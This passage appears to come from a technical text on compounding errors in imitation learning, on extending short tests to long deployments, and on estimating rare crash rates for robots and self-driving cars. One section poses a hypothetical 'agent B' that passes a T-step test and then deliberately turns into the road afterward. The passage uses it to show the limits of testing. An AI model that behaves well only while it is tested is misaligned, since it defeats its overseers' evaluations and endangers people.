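The proof replaces the expert with the controller one step at a time. Each replacement changes a single action, which is wrong with probability ε on average and, if wrong, adds at most u to the total penalty. If the expert needs ten steps to get the car back into its lane and each step adds a penalty of 1, then u is 10, and an error rate of 0.001 over 1,000 steps adds at most 10. If the wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u is about T and the bound is again εT². Labels from the expert can't help after such a mistake, because no action would bring the car back.

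DAgger guarantees a small error rate on the situations the controller itself gets into only if some policy of the chosen type fits all the collected data well and the training method meets a technical condition that Ross and colleagues call "no regret". Their proof for finite data also needs on the order of T² rounds if each round adds only a few drives, which is a million rounds for a 1,000-step drive. They expect a sharper analysis to reduce this to roughly the order of T.

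In practice they needed far fewer. They tested the algorithm on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A person steered with a joystick to provide the examples. The controller was a linear function of the colours in a 25-by-19-pixel image. It updated the steering five times a second while the kart moved at a fixed speed. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 data points.

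Behaviour cloning did not improve as the human expert drove more laps. The laps were nearly alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. Controllers trained with SMILe, an earlier method that gradually mixes learned policies into the expert's, still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's controller almost never fell off after five rounds, and the one it produced after 15 rounds never did.

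In the second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The recordings therefore had no examples of how to get over an obstacle from right against it, and a copy that ended up there often got stuck. With DAgger, Mario travelled about 3,000 units on average in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The best result (3,030) came from letting the expert choose some of the actions in early rounds, which freed Mario when he was stuck and so produced more varied data.

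Errors compounded much less when the same methods were used to read handwritten words. The program predicted each letter from its image and the letter it had predicted just before. Ordinary training got 83.6% of the characters right and DAgger got 85.5%. The words average about eight letters, and an earlier mistake changes only a small part of the next input.

Linear and quadratic growth also appear in *Projected Distillation* (2026), which analyses training on corrected versions of answers. One of the error terms grows linearly with the length of the answer if each correction changes only a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and quadratically if each correction rewrites the whole answer.

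### When longer drives do no harm

The bound εT² holds the error rate fixed as the drive gets longer. A team with a fixed number of recorded drives does better than this bound suggests, because longer drives also contain more examples. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) credits Foster, Block and Misra (2024) with showing that a longer drive may then do no harm at all, provided that training minimises the *log-loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gave to the expert's actual action. A low log-loss keeps the copy's distribution over whole episodes close to the expert's, whereas the older analysis was based on single steps.

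The reason is easiest to see when the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and chooses among discrete actions, such as buttons. Suppose the expert's policy is one of N candidates, and the team picks any candidate that matches all n recorded drives. The calculation is the same as for the rule of three, except that any of the N candidates could match all n drives by luck. With 95% confidence, the share of drives in which the chosen candidate ever departs from the expert is at most ln(N/0.05)/n.

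For a million candidates and 1,000 recorded drives, that share is 1.7%, whether the drives last 100 steps or 10,000, because the formula doesn't contain T. If the total reward of a drive is at most 1, the copy loses at most 0.017 on average. If the reward can be up to 1 per step, the loss can grow with T, but only linearly.

The argument fails if the controller uses a separate rule for each time step. With M possible rules per step there are M^T candidates, and the logarithm of that number is T log M, which brings back the factor T. The argument also fails if none of the candidates is the expert's policy, because there may then be no candidate that matches the recordings.

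*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggests that this second failure is common in practice. The paper studied simulated walkers, humanoids and dogs in tasks where the learner sees only part of the state, so it may be unable to reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly. The loss grew strongly with the horizon under behaviour cloning and less under DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on the horizon in similar tasks where the learner could represent the expert. *To Distill or Decide?* therefore suggests that the more fundamental cause of the growth is a learner that cannot represent the expert, rather than a shortage of recordings. This evidence is only suggestive, because it compares results across two sets of experiments.

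Unreliable labels can have a similar effect. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers an expert whose answers are sometimes corrupted. It constructs a case in which two policies look similar when judged by the noisy answers, but the difference between their whole episodes grows with the horizon. No analysis can remove this dependence on the horizon without an extra condition on the noise.

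### Steering angles instead of buttons

Ross and Bagnell's bound and the horizon-free result both require the copy to choose exactly the expert's action most of the time. This is possible when the actions are button presses, but a steering angle is a real number. Under both theorems, steering 3.201 degrees where the expert steered 3.200 is a mistake. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner with n perfect examples of a function that changes only gradually can reduce its typical error to about 1/n and still almost never match the function exactly. A report of 99.9% agreement on steering must therefore use a chosen tolerance, and the theorems don't cover differences smaller than that tolerance.

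Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small steering errors by a controller trained to copy an expert can grow exponentially, even if every disturbance dies away both when nobody controls the system and when the expert does. Their proof centres on a pair of systems simple enough to work through by hand. The pair has one free parameter, and setting it to 0.2 gives the following numbers.

The state consists of an offset x from the intended course and a second quantity y. The controller adds u to the next x and v to the next y. The team doesn't know which of two systems it has:

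System 1: next x = 1.2x + 0.3y + u, next y = −0.3x + 0.6y + v

System 2: next x = −0.95x + 0.3y + u, next y = 0.6y + v

Without control, both systems settle back to zero. System 1 does so because a positive x pushes y down, and the lower y then pulls x back.

The expert keeps x at 0 throughout the recordings by choosing u = −0.3y and v = 0. Both systems then produce identical recordings, in which y shrinks by 40% per step.

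The copy has to learn u = −0.3y, which cancels the link through which y used to pull x back. It also needs some response to x, but the recordings contain no example of one. Suppose it learns u = −0.3y + ax for some number a. The offset is then multiplied at each step by 1.2 + a in system 1 and by −0.95 + a in system 2. The real experts would use a = −1.2 in system 1 and a = 0.95 in system 2, which removes any offset in one step. If the copy uses the value for the wrong system, the offset more than doubles at every step. With the best compromise, a = −0.125, the offset still grows by 7.5% per step in both systems, so an initial error of one millimetre becomes 1.4 metres after 100 steps.

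The full theorem adds a region where the expert follows a curved function that no learner can recover perfectly from finitely many examples, which supplies the initial error. Over H steps, the copy's expected loss in use is at least a constant times 1.05^H times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is about 131 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. If doubling the number of demonstrations halves the error on the expert's data, the team has to double that number for every 14 extra steps to keep this lower limit constant.

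The theorem covers every training method that uses only the recordings, even if the method is also given how each outcome is scored. It applies to policies that Simchowitz and colleagues call simple, meaning that the action depends smoothly on the current state and any random noise is the same in every state. If the system can be unstable without control, they show that the factor can be as large as 2^H and that no type of policy avoids the exponential growth.

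These are worst cases, and the proof depends on the team not knowing the dynamics. A team that knew them could restrict its search to controllers that stabilise the system. A physical car is also usually less of a problem than a pair of systems designed to be confused with each other. But the construction shows that even when the system is stable, a controller can have a low error on the expert's data and a high error in use.

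Simchowitz and colleagues also trained standard methods on their hard system. In one behaviour cloning run, the error on held-out expert data fell while the deviation in actual use rose, so choosing the controller with the lowest validation error would have meant choosing one of the worst. Random inputs did better than every learned policy because the system damps random disturbances.

More elaborate policies did better than plain behaviour cloning, particularly those using *action chunking*, in which the controller chooses several actions at once and carries them out without observing the system in between. Within a chunk, the copy can't react wrongly to its own errors, and the system's natural damping has time to work. This explanation may be incomplete. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that chunks of k actions reduce the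 worst-case growth over H steps from 2^H to about (k+1)^(H/k). For 40 steps and chunks of eight, it falls from about a trillion to 59,000, but the growth is still exponential in H. A controller that picks each action from an earlier state gets the same reduction without chunks.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) measured how robots' success varied with the number of actions they carried out before looking again. Compounding errors clearly affected the results only with the smallest training set, 100 demonstrations. With more data, it mattered more whether the expert's actions depended on the past as well as the current state. So the exponential bounds describe how errors can compound, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens with ordinary robots.

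### What agreement with recordings can bound

For discrete actions, an evaluation should report the share of recorded drives in which the copy matches the expert at every step. A per-step accuracy of 99.9% barely constrains this share. With 1,000 steps per drive, the share would be about 37% if mistakes were independent, up to 99.9% if they all fell in the same few drives, and zero if every drive contained exactly one.

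Testing a controller on whole recorded drives can certify a limit on how often it will depart from the expert. Suppose a deterministic controller matches a deterministic expert at every step of 300 held-out drives. By the rule of three, it departs from the expert in at most about 1% of drives, with 95% confidence. The same limit holds when the controller drives itself, because the two are in the same situations until the first mismatch. The limit doesn't depend on what happens after a mismatch, so the tester needs no assumption about recovery. But the real drives must start from the same mix of situations as the recordings and be no longer.

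A tester cannot count exact matches when actions are continuous, and has to know how the system responds to small errors. Rounding the actions to a fixed list of values makes exact matches possible again but adds an error at every step. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) finds that these errors can accumulate without limit unless the system itself is stable enough.

The same level of agreement with the expert can also carry different risks of failure on different hardware. Many robot arms move to commanded positions using a control loop that acts like a spring and a damper. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) bounds the probability of failure using the product of the error on held-out data and the amount the loop amplifies it. The bound is tightest for soft, heavily damped settings and loosest for stiff, lightly damped ones. A team that compares settings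 only by error on held-out data may therefore choose the one that fails more often.

Simchowitz and colleagues give two conditions under which a small error on the expert's data limits the loss in use. One is that the recordings cover the neighbourhood of the expert's path, for instance because somebody added random disturbances while the expert drove. If the expert also stabilises the system and the copy's error on them is small enough, the bound on the loss grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

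The other condition is that the *copy* makes disturbances die away. If they shrink by 10% per step from the start, and the copy's action changes by at most one unit per unit of state, the loss in use is at most 30 times the copy's total error along the expert's path. Testing on held-out recordings can't establish this condition, as the two hand-worked systems show. The tester has to push the controller off course by a known amount, let it run, and measure whether it comes back. Ross and colleagues' kart would have failed this test after behaviour cloning, no matter how many laps the person had recorded.

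## Episodes shorter than the deployment

The bounds so far compare a test and a deployment of the same length. Now suppose a company tests an agent for T steps and then leaves it running. The company has no observations from step T+1 onward.

For a discounted value, the missing part has a simple limit. The rewards after the first T steps add up to at most

γ^T + γ^(T+1) + γ^(T+2) + … = γ^T/(1−γ)

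If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the maximum discounted value is 1/(1−γ), and a test of T steps leaves a share γ^T of it unmeasured. With γ = 0.99, that share is 37% for a test of 100 steps and 1% for one of 459 steps. If an agent averages a discounted total of 50 over the first 100 steps, its full value lies between 50 and 86.6.

Reducing the unseen share to 1% takes about 4.6 effective horizons. The delivery robot's effective horizon is as long as its eight-hour shift, so it would have to run continuously for about 37 hours. The ten-minute test leaves 98% unseen.

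A company that minds a collision tomorrow as much as one today can't use this limit, because it depends on discounting.

### Two agents that pass the same test

Suppose the company wants to claim that its robot never drives into the road. Agent A never does. Agent B follows the same rule as A but counts its steps and turns into the road at step T+1.

During the first T steps the two agents choose the same actions with the same probabilities, so each possible record of a T-step test is as likely for A as for B. Any pass/fail rule based on these records therefore passes both agents with the same probability. More runs or a better simulator wouldn't change this. If the company doubles the length of the test, a different agent B could wait twice as long before behaving differently from A.

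Such an agent can arise by accident. A log file may fill the robot's disk after nine hours, or a 16-bit counter of seconds may overflow after 18 hours. The robot's surroundings can also change. For example, it may drive badly in the dark, which the tests would miss if they all ended before dusk.

A tester needs a stronger assumption than limited memory to rule out B and extend the results of a short test to a longer deployment. A deterministic system with N possible states must return to an earlier state within N steps and then repeat itself, so a run of N steps shows everything it will ever do from that start. But N counts every combination of the agent's memory and its surroundings, and a single kilobyte of memory already has about 10^2466 possible contents.

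### Starting tests where long runs go

One such assumption is that what happens next depends only on the current state, not on how much time has passed. If so, a ten-minute stretch starting from a given state carries the same risk in the last hour of a shift as in the first.

An eight-hour shift consists of 48 ten-minute stretches. The tester can draw starting states at random from those in which the stretches begin, such as a battery at 30%, mud on the lens and a map that is off by two metres. If 1,000 such tests produce no collision, the rule of three limits the average risk per stretch to 0.3%. The risk for the whole shift is then at most 48 × 0.3%, or about 14%, even if the stretches are not independent. A thousand collision-free tests that start with a full battery and a clean lens would support the 0.3% limit only for the first ten minutes of the shift.

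To know which states belong in the test, somebody must already have run a robot for whole shifts. If that robot was an earlier version, the new one may get into different states. If no state is more than five times as common at the start of a stretch as it was with the earlier version, the limit for the shift rises to 72%.

The saved state has to include the agent's memory. If the controller keeps a counter, the tester must restore it along with the battery and the lens. Agent B would fail this kind of test if any saved state had its counter close to T.

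The tester doesn't need to collect starting states if the system *mixes* rapidly, meaning that its starting state soon has almost no effect on its behaviour. The machine in the earlier example breaks with probability 1% per step and, once broken, gets repaired with probability 10% per step. If one such machine starts out working and another starts out broken, the difference in their probabilities of being broken shrinks by 11% at every step, and 0.3% of it remains after 50 steps. From then on, either machine is broken about 9.1% of the time, so a tester can discard the first 50 steps and average over the rest.

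Mixing supports claims about a system's average behaviour, but it undermines claims that the system will never enter a forbidden state. A system that keeps mixing will eventually reach any state whose long-run frequency is above zero.

A short test also can't establish that a system mixes. Suppose the machine can also develop a permanent fault, with probability 1 in 10,000 per step. Only about 1% of 100-step tests would contain the fault, and in the rest the machine would appear to mix. The fault has a 94% chance of occurring over the 28,800 steps of a shift.

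### A one-step check that holds for ever

Engineers can prove that an agent never reaches a forbidden state by finding an *invariant set*, a set of states that the agent cannot leave. The agent must start in the set, the set must contain no forbidden state, and every state in the set must lead only to states in the set. The agent will then still be in the set after one step, and therefore after two, and after any number of steps.

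Suppose that every second the controller halves the delivery robot's distance from the middle of the pavement, while gusts and wheel slip push the robot sideways by at most 10 cm. If the robot is at most 20 cm from the middle, it will be at most 10 + 10 = 20 cm away a second later. This arithmetic shows, without a long simulation, that a robot that starts within 20 cm of the middle always stays within 20 cm, so it never reaches a kerb 50 cm away.

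A *barrier function* expresses the same idea by assigning a number to each state. The number is at most zero in the starting states and above zero in the forbidden ones, and no step can take it from zero or below to above zero. In the example, the number is the distance from the middle minus 20 cm.

Because the check covers every state in the set, including every value of a counter, it would expose agent B. It also works when the simulator is slightly wrong. If the predicted position can be off by up to g centimetres per step, the invariant set must widen to 20 + 2g centimetres on either side. An error of 5 cm widens it to 30 cm, and the guarantee holds until g exceeds 15 cm. The effect of earlier errors shrinks over time here, as in any system with a Lipschitz constant below 1.

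The argument holds only if the disturbance has a hard limit. Suppose a gust strong enough to push the robot out of the set occurs once every million seconds on average. The robot then has a 2.8% chance of leaving the set in a single shift and a nearly 100% chance of leaving it in a year of daily shifts.

For most systems, finding out how large g can be is the difficult part. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, estimate it separately for each state and control input. They start from simple equations of motion and a detailed simulator whose outcomes are partly random. Their *simulation-gap function* is an upper limit on the difference between the next state according to the equations and the simulator's average next state. They compute it as follows:

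1. Choose sample states so close together that every state lies within a distance r of a sample.
2. For each sample and each control input, calculate the next state from the equations, and average the simulator's next state over many one-step runs.
3. Fit a smooth function that lies above all the measured differences by a safety margin.
4. Add an allowance for the states between the samples and another for sampling error.

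A controller designed with the equations can then treat the gap as a disturbance of limited size, like the gusts.

The method requires a finite list of control inputs and a simulator that can start from every sample state. It also requires an upper limit on the variance of the simulator's outcomes, and limits on how quickly the equations, the simulator's average and the fitted function change from one state to the next. Sangeerth and colleagues estimate the variance and the rates of change from data. These estimates can miss a narrow region between two samples, such as a patch of ice, which the allowance is meant to cover. The number of samples needed also rises steeply with the number of quantities in the state. Halving r multiplies it by eight for three quantities and by about 4,000 for twelve.

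Sangeerth and colleagues tried the method on a model of a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in the Gazebo simulator. The robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting position when it used a controller based on their earlier method, which ignored the simulator's randomness. It had no collisions in 1,000 runs with the new controller. In a second simulator, the earlier method failed to keep a pendulum within its permitted range of speeds. With the new controller, the average of 1,000 runs stayed within the range.

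The theorem covers only the expected trajectory. An average path can pass safely between two obstacles even if half the runs hit one and half hit the other. The best evidence about individual TurtleBot runs is therefore the 1,000 runs without a collision. By the rule of three, they give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.3% on the collision rate from that starting position.

The paper's stated guarantee of 95.95% for the TurtleBot also looks doubtful. The proof bounds the chance of a sampling error at a single state and input, but the controller relies on every state and input at once. Putting the printed variance limits and margins into the paper's own formula also gives about 57%, not 95.95%. The paper measures the gap between the equations and the Gazebo simulator, and leaves measuring the gap to a real robot for future work.

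### Planning less far ahead than the task

Without an invariant set, a developer may want simulated runs as long as the deployment, but longer runs give the simulator's errors more time to grow. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies this trade-off for planning, where a program uses a model to choose a policy. The policy is judged with a fixed discount factor γ_eval, such as 0.99, but the program may plan with a smaller γ.

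They bound the loss, meaning the difference in real value between the best policy and the chosen one. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

loss ≤ [1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ)] + 2/(1−γ)² × √( ln(2·S·A·Π/δ) / 2n )

The bound holds with probability 1−δ for S states, A actions and a model estimated from n observations of each action in each state. The bracket is the difference between the two effective horizons. It accounts for the loss from ignoring late rewards, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The remaining term accounts for the loss from errors in the model, and it grows with the square of the planning horizon.

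Π is the number of policies that are optimal for at least one set of transition probabilities, with the rewards held fixed. With γ = 0 there is only one such policy (barring ties), which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. As γ rises, more policies can be optimal, so the planner has more chances to pick one that looks good only because its model is wrong. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a model with many parameters fits the noise in its training data.

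The bound gives the direction of the effect but is too loose for choosing a horizon. For example, a problem might have ten states and two actions, with γ_eval = 0.99, 95% confidence and 10,000 observations of each action in each state. With Π at its maximum of 1,024, the bound is smallest at a planning horizon of about ten steps, where it still allows a loss of 95 out of 100.

The experiments are more convincing. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision problems with ten states and two actions. For each problem they drew many datasets of 5 to 50 short runs, built a model from each dataset, planned with different values of γ and scored the resulting policies in the true problem with γ_eval = 0.99. The best γ rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below about 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps. Planning with the true horizon of 100 steps gave worse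 policies. This is partly because each action led to one of five randomly chosen states, so these systems probably mix quickly and offer little reward for planning far ahead.

The same pattern appeared in RockSample, a simulated rover task with episodes of hundreds of steps. The planner had an exact simulator but could run only a limited number of simulated trajectories before each move. An intermediate planning depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth grew as the number of trajectories rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

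Developers can choose γ by cross-validation, planning with one part of the data and scoring the resulting policy in a model built from the rest. This performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ for every amount of data tested. Jiang and colleagues warn that the scores can be biased, because a model built from little data contains too little randomness and may give a short-sighted policy too high a score.

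*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) criticises the earlier bounds for ignoring the structure of the problem. Its bound depends on how strongly actions influence the next state. If actions have no influence, a planner loses nothing by considering only the immediate reward. The results also suggest that shorter horizons can help when the agent observes only part of the state.

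None of this justifies a shorter test, because Jiang and colleagues shortened only the horizon used to choose the policy and still judged each policy over the full horizon.

### Short simulated runs from real states

Developers can also use short simulated runs to cover the later parts of a task by starting the runs from states recorded in the real environment. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) calls these *branched rollouts*. Its algorithm picks a random state from real experience, simulates k steps from it with the current policy and a learned model, and trains the policy on the result. An older algorithm, Dyna (1990), did this with k = 1.

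The recorded states come from an earlier policy, so they are slightly out of date. Let ε_π be the largest total variation distance between the action choices of the earlier and current policies in any state, and let ε_m be the model's average error on the earlier policy's states. In the bound that Janner and colleagues derive, leaving out a constant factor, extending the rollout from k to k+1 steps reduces the error from outdated states by γ^k·ε_π/(1−γ) but adds (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ). The addition is always larger than the reduction, so taking the bound literally would mean not using the model at all.

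Janner and colleagues considered this too pessimistic. They measured how the model's error grew as the policy changed and found that it grew more slowly with more training data. If a developer can estimate the error ε′ on the *current* policy's states, the added term is only ε′/(1−γ), and another step is worthwhile as long as γ^k·ε_π is larger than ε′. With γ = 0.99 and ε′ half as large as ε_π, the best length is 69 steps.

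In practice the best rollouts were shorter. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 1,000-step episodes, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. When Janner and colleagues replayed a 450-step hopping sequence in the model 1,000 times, the predictions spread out and the rhythm of the hops gradually disappeared.

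Short rollouts became standard, and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) puts the usual range at 1 to 20 steps. But a learner that stops each rollout after k steps has to estimate the value of everything that follows, which can again be as large as γ^k/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and ten steps, that is about 90% of the maximum value. The paper notes that rollouts often end in states whose values the learner has never trained on, which can lead to large overestimates. It proposes continuing each rollout until the model becomes too uncertain. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) reaches more than 100 steps with a model that predicts the result of several actions at once, so it feeds its output back into itself less often.

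Testers can use branched rollouts too. A k-step simulation that starts from a state recorded in the seventh hour of a shift can reveal problems that appear only late in the shift, and the simulator's errors have only those k steps to build up.

### Reweighting records of another policy

A company with records of full-length deployments may not need a simulator. Suppose an old version of the delivery robot has worked whole shifts, and the company wants to predict how a new version would do. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates this by giving more weight to recorded runs that the new version would have been more likely than the old one to produce.

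The weight of a run is the probability of the run under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The street's own transition probabilities appear in both and cancel out, so nobody needs to know them. What remains is one ratio for each action:

weight = [π_new(a₁|s₁)/π_old(a₁|s₁)] × [π_new(a₂|s₂)/π_old(a₂|s₂)] × …

The weighted average of the recorded rewards is correct on average if the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

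The problem is that the weights multiply across steps. Suppose that at every step the old policy passes an obstacle on the left or the right with equal probability, while the new one goes left 65.8% of the time. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.316 for left and 0.684 for right. Under the old policy, this ratio averages 1, and its *second moment*, the average of its square, is 1.1. After 100 steps, the second moment of the weight is 1.1^100, or about 13,800. A typical run has a weight of about 0.005, and a few rare runs have weights large enough to bring the average up to 1. As a rough guide, 13,800 recorded runs give about as much information as one run of the new policy. For the 600 steps of the ten-minute test, it would take about 7 × 10²⁴ recorded runs.

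Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) note in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* that common refinements, such as weighting each reward only by the actions that came before it, reduce the variance, but it generally still grows exponentially with the horizon. In the worst case, the error of any estimator must grow this way.

They avoid the growth in less extreme cases by weighting single steps instead of whole runs. Their example is an agent that moves around a circle of states. Suppose the old policy moves clockwise 60% of the time and the new one 40%. The weight for a 100-step run then has a second moment of about 5 million. But both policies visit all the states equally often in the long run, so you can estimate the new policy's average reward per step by weighting each recorded step only by the ratio for its own action. That weight has a second moment of 1.17 however long the run is.

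In general the two policies visit states with different frequencies, so each step needs a further weight w(s), the new policy's long-run frequency of state s divided by the old policy's. Nobody has observed the new policy's frequencies, but the share of time that policy spends in a state must equal the share of its steps that lead there. Liu and colleagues turn this into a condition on the recorded data and search for the w that comes closest to satisfying it.

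This works only under several assumptions:

- The records contain the full state.
- The new policy has a single long-run distribution over states, which a system with several different permanent faults would not have.
- The old policy visited every state.
- The functions used to check the balance are varied enough to detect an error in w. If they include the new policy's true value function, the largest imbalance they detect limits the error in the estimated reward.

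Liu and colleagues tested the method on a taxi moving around a small grid, a pendulum and a traffic simulator. On the taxi task, it was almost as accurate as running the new policy directly. It also improved as the recorded runs got longer, whereas the ordinary weights did worse. The conditions were favourable because the old and new taxi policies were taken from the same training process, after 950 and 1,000 rounds, and all the tests were simulated.

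On a real pavement, the records may omit something that affects the outcome, such as mud on the lens, and the estimate can then be wrong even if the action ratios are correct. If the old robot stayed indoors whenever it snowed, reweighting its records can't show how the new one drives in snow.

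## Self-driving cars and failures too rare to observe

Deaths are the outcome that matters most for cars, but they are too rare to appear in any ordinary test. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, where people drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND used this rate to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no more dangerous than human drivers.

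Suppose the cars are exactly as dangerous as people, with a probability of death p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. By the rule of three, with miles in place of runs, the distance they have only a 5% chance of covering without a death is

n = ln(20)/p = 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years.

Even a much safer car could easily fail this test. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and after two, to about 578 million.

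Showing that a car is *better* than people by a modest margin takes far longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and a car 20% safer would cause about 44. The difference of 11 is about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the car's count, just enough for 95% confidence. The paper argues that the normal distribution, which RAND and two companies used, is inaccurate for small counts, and it proposes a different criterion for zero to ten fatal crashes.

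All these miles also have to come from the same policy. A company that updates its software every month can combine miles from different months only if it assumes that no update made the car more dangerous.

Injuries are easier to count. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough. But a low injury rate limits the death rate only if the tester knows what share of the car's injury crashes would be fatal, and that share may differ from the share for human drivers.

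### Making dangerous moments common

Most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones, so copying natural traffic in a simulator saves little except fuel. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous situations more frequent and then corrects the result. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the procedure:

1. Start from the natural distribution of situations, p, and choose a harsher one, q.
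2. Draw N test situations x₁, …, x_N from q.
3. Run the car in each one, and record I(xᵢ) = 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.
4. Weight each crash by the frequency of its situation in natural traffic divided by its frequency in the test.

The estimate is

crash rate ≈ (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it can in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the tested car hits it in 1% of those cases and never crashes otherwise. The true crash rate is then one per million encounters. Natural simulation needs 100 million encounters to produce about 100 crashes, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about 10%.

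Now suppose the simulated car in front brakes hard in half of all encounters. Each hard-braking case gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 encounters there are about 10,000 hard stops and 100 crashes, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, which is again one in a million. The standard error is also about 10%, but this method needs only a five-thousandth as many runs.

The saving depends on knowing which encounters are dangerous. Suppose the car also has an unknown fault that causes a crash in one of every million ordinary encounters, which doubles the true crash rate. The test contains about 10,000 ordinary encounters, so there is a 99% chance that the fault causes no crash during the test and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the remaining 1% of tests, a single such crash has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about fifty times the true rate. The estimate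 is correct on average over many tests, but wrong in almost every individual test.

Weighting a whole drive has the same problem as reweighting old records. The weight is a product of ratios, and a real drive has so many steps and other vehicles that the product can vary wildly. In 2023 Feng and colleagues published a method in *Nature* that keeps most of these ratios at 1. Their simulated drivers behave naturally except at critical moments, when a neural network controls whether one of them makes a dangerous move. Critical moments are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning has little to learn from, so they deleted the uncritical steps from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They called this approach *dense reinforcement learning*.

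They used the method to test a real automated car among simulated vehicles on test tracks, and reported that it made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the same speedup applied to deaths, 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000.

### The traffic model stays in the answer

Importance weights correct the tester's choice of q and nothing else. The average of a weighted result over the test distribution is

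Σ q(x) · I(x) · p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) · I(x)

The harsher distribution q cancels, leaving the crash rate under p. But p is a model, usually fitted to recordings of human traffic. If real drivers brake hard in one of every 5,000 encounters instead of the one in 10,000 that p assumes, the real crash rate in the example is twice the estimate, however many encounters the tester simulates.

The total variation distance between these two kinds of traffic is 0.0001, which is negligible for most purposes but very large relative to the probability of a rare event. Adding it to the estimate as an allowance gives an upper limit of 101 crashes per million encounters, about fifty times the true rate. This method is impractical for deaths. A mile at 25 miles per hour takes 144 one-second steps, so the per-step model error would have to be below about one in 13 billion for the allowance per mile to be as small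 as the human death rate.

A limit on the ratio of real to simulated frequency is more useful here. If no situation is more than twice as common on the road as in the model, and the car reacts the same way in both, then the real crash rate is at most twice the simulated one. But the tester has to know this ratio for situations that may hardly appear in the recordings.

The simulation also models how other drivers react. Recordings of human traffic contain reactions to human drivers, who rarely stop suddenly for a plastic bag. If a self-driving car stops for one and the simulated driver behind it always pays attention, the simulation will miss the rear-end crashes caused by real drivers looking at their phones.

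*TeraSim* (2025) used a simulator of this kind to estimate the crash rate of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program. From about 6,000 test episodes, it estimated 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles. The paper compares this with a human rate of 1.86 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, about 2,000 times lower. Contrary to the paper's claim, these results don't validate the simulator's ability to estimate crash rates, because that would require a comparison with Autoware's own crash rate on real roads. The test also gave the planner the true positions of all surrounding objects and the state of the traffic lights, so it could not reveal crashes caused by a camera failing to detect something.

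### Replaying fatal crashes

Starting from real crashes avoids the need to model how often dangerous situations occur. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) did this for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. They took the fatal crashes of 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo's taxis now operate, reconstructed them in a simulator, and replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software.

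There were 72 crashes, many involving two vehicles, so the researchers ran separate simulations with the software as the *initiator*, whose behaviour started the conflict, and as the *responder*. SafeCarNews' *Waymo simulates how autonomous cars prevent fatal collisions*, a reprint of the company's announcement, reports 91 simulations, 52 of them with the software as initiator.

In the initiator role, the software prevented every crash without any urgent evasive manoeuvre. A car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights never creates many of these conflicts. Scanlon and colleagues estimated that the software would have prevented 82% of crashes in the responder role. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) adds that it avoided or softened every crash, including all 20 simulated ones with a pedestrian or cyclist, except those in which another vehicle struck it from behind.

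*Collision avoidance effectiveness*, a follow-up on Waymo's website, provides a human benchmark for the 82% figure. It reran the responder cases with NIEON, a reference model of a human driver, leaving out crashes in which the car was struck from behind. The model behaves as the software did until the conflict starts, so the comparison measures only how well each avoids a crash once a conflict has begun, not how well it avoids conflicts.

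These simulations are good evidence that the software can handle the kinds of situations that have killed people in Chandler, but much weaker evidence about its crash rate. The three reasons for this have little to do with the quality of the reconstructions.

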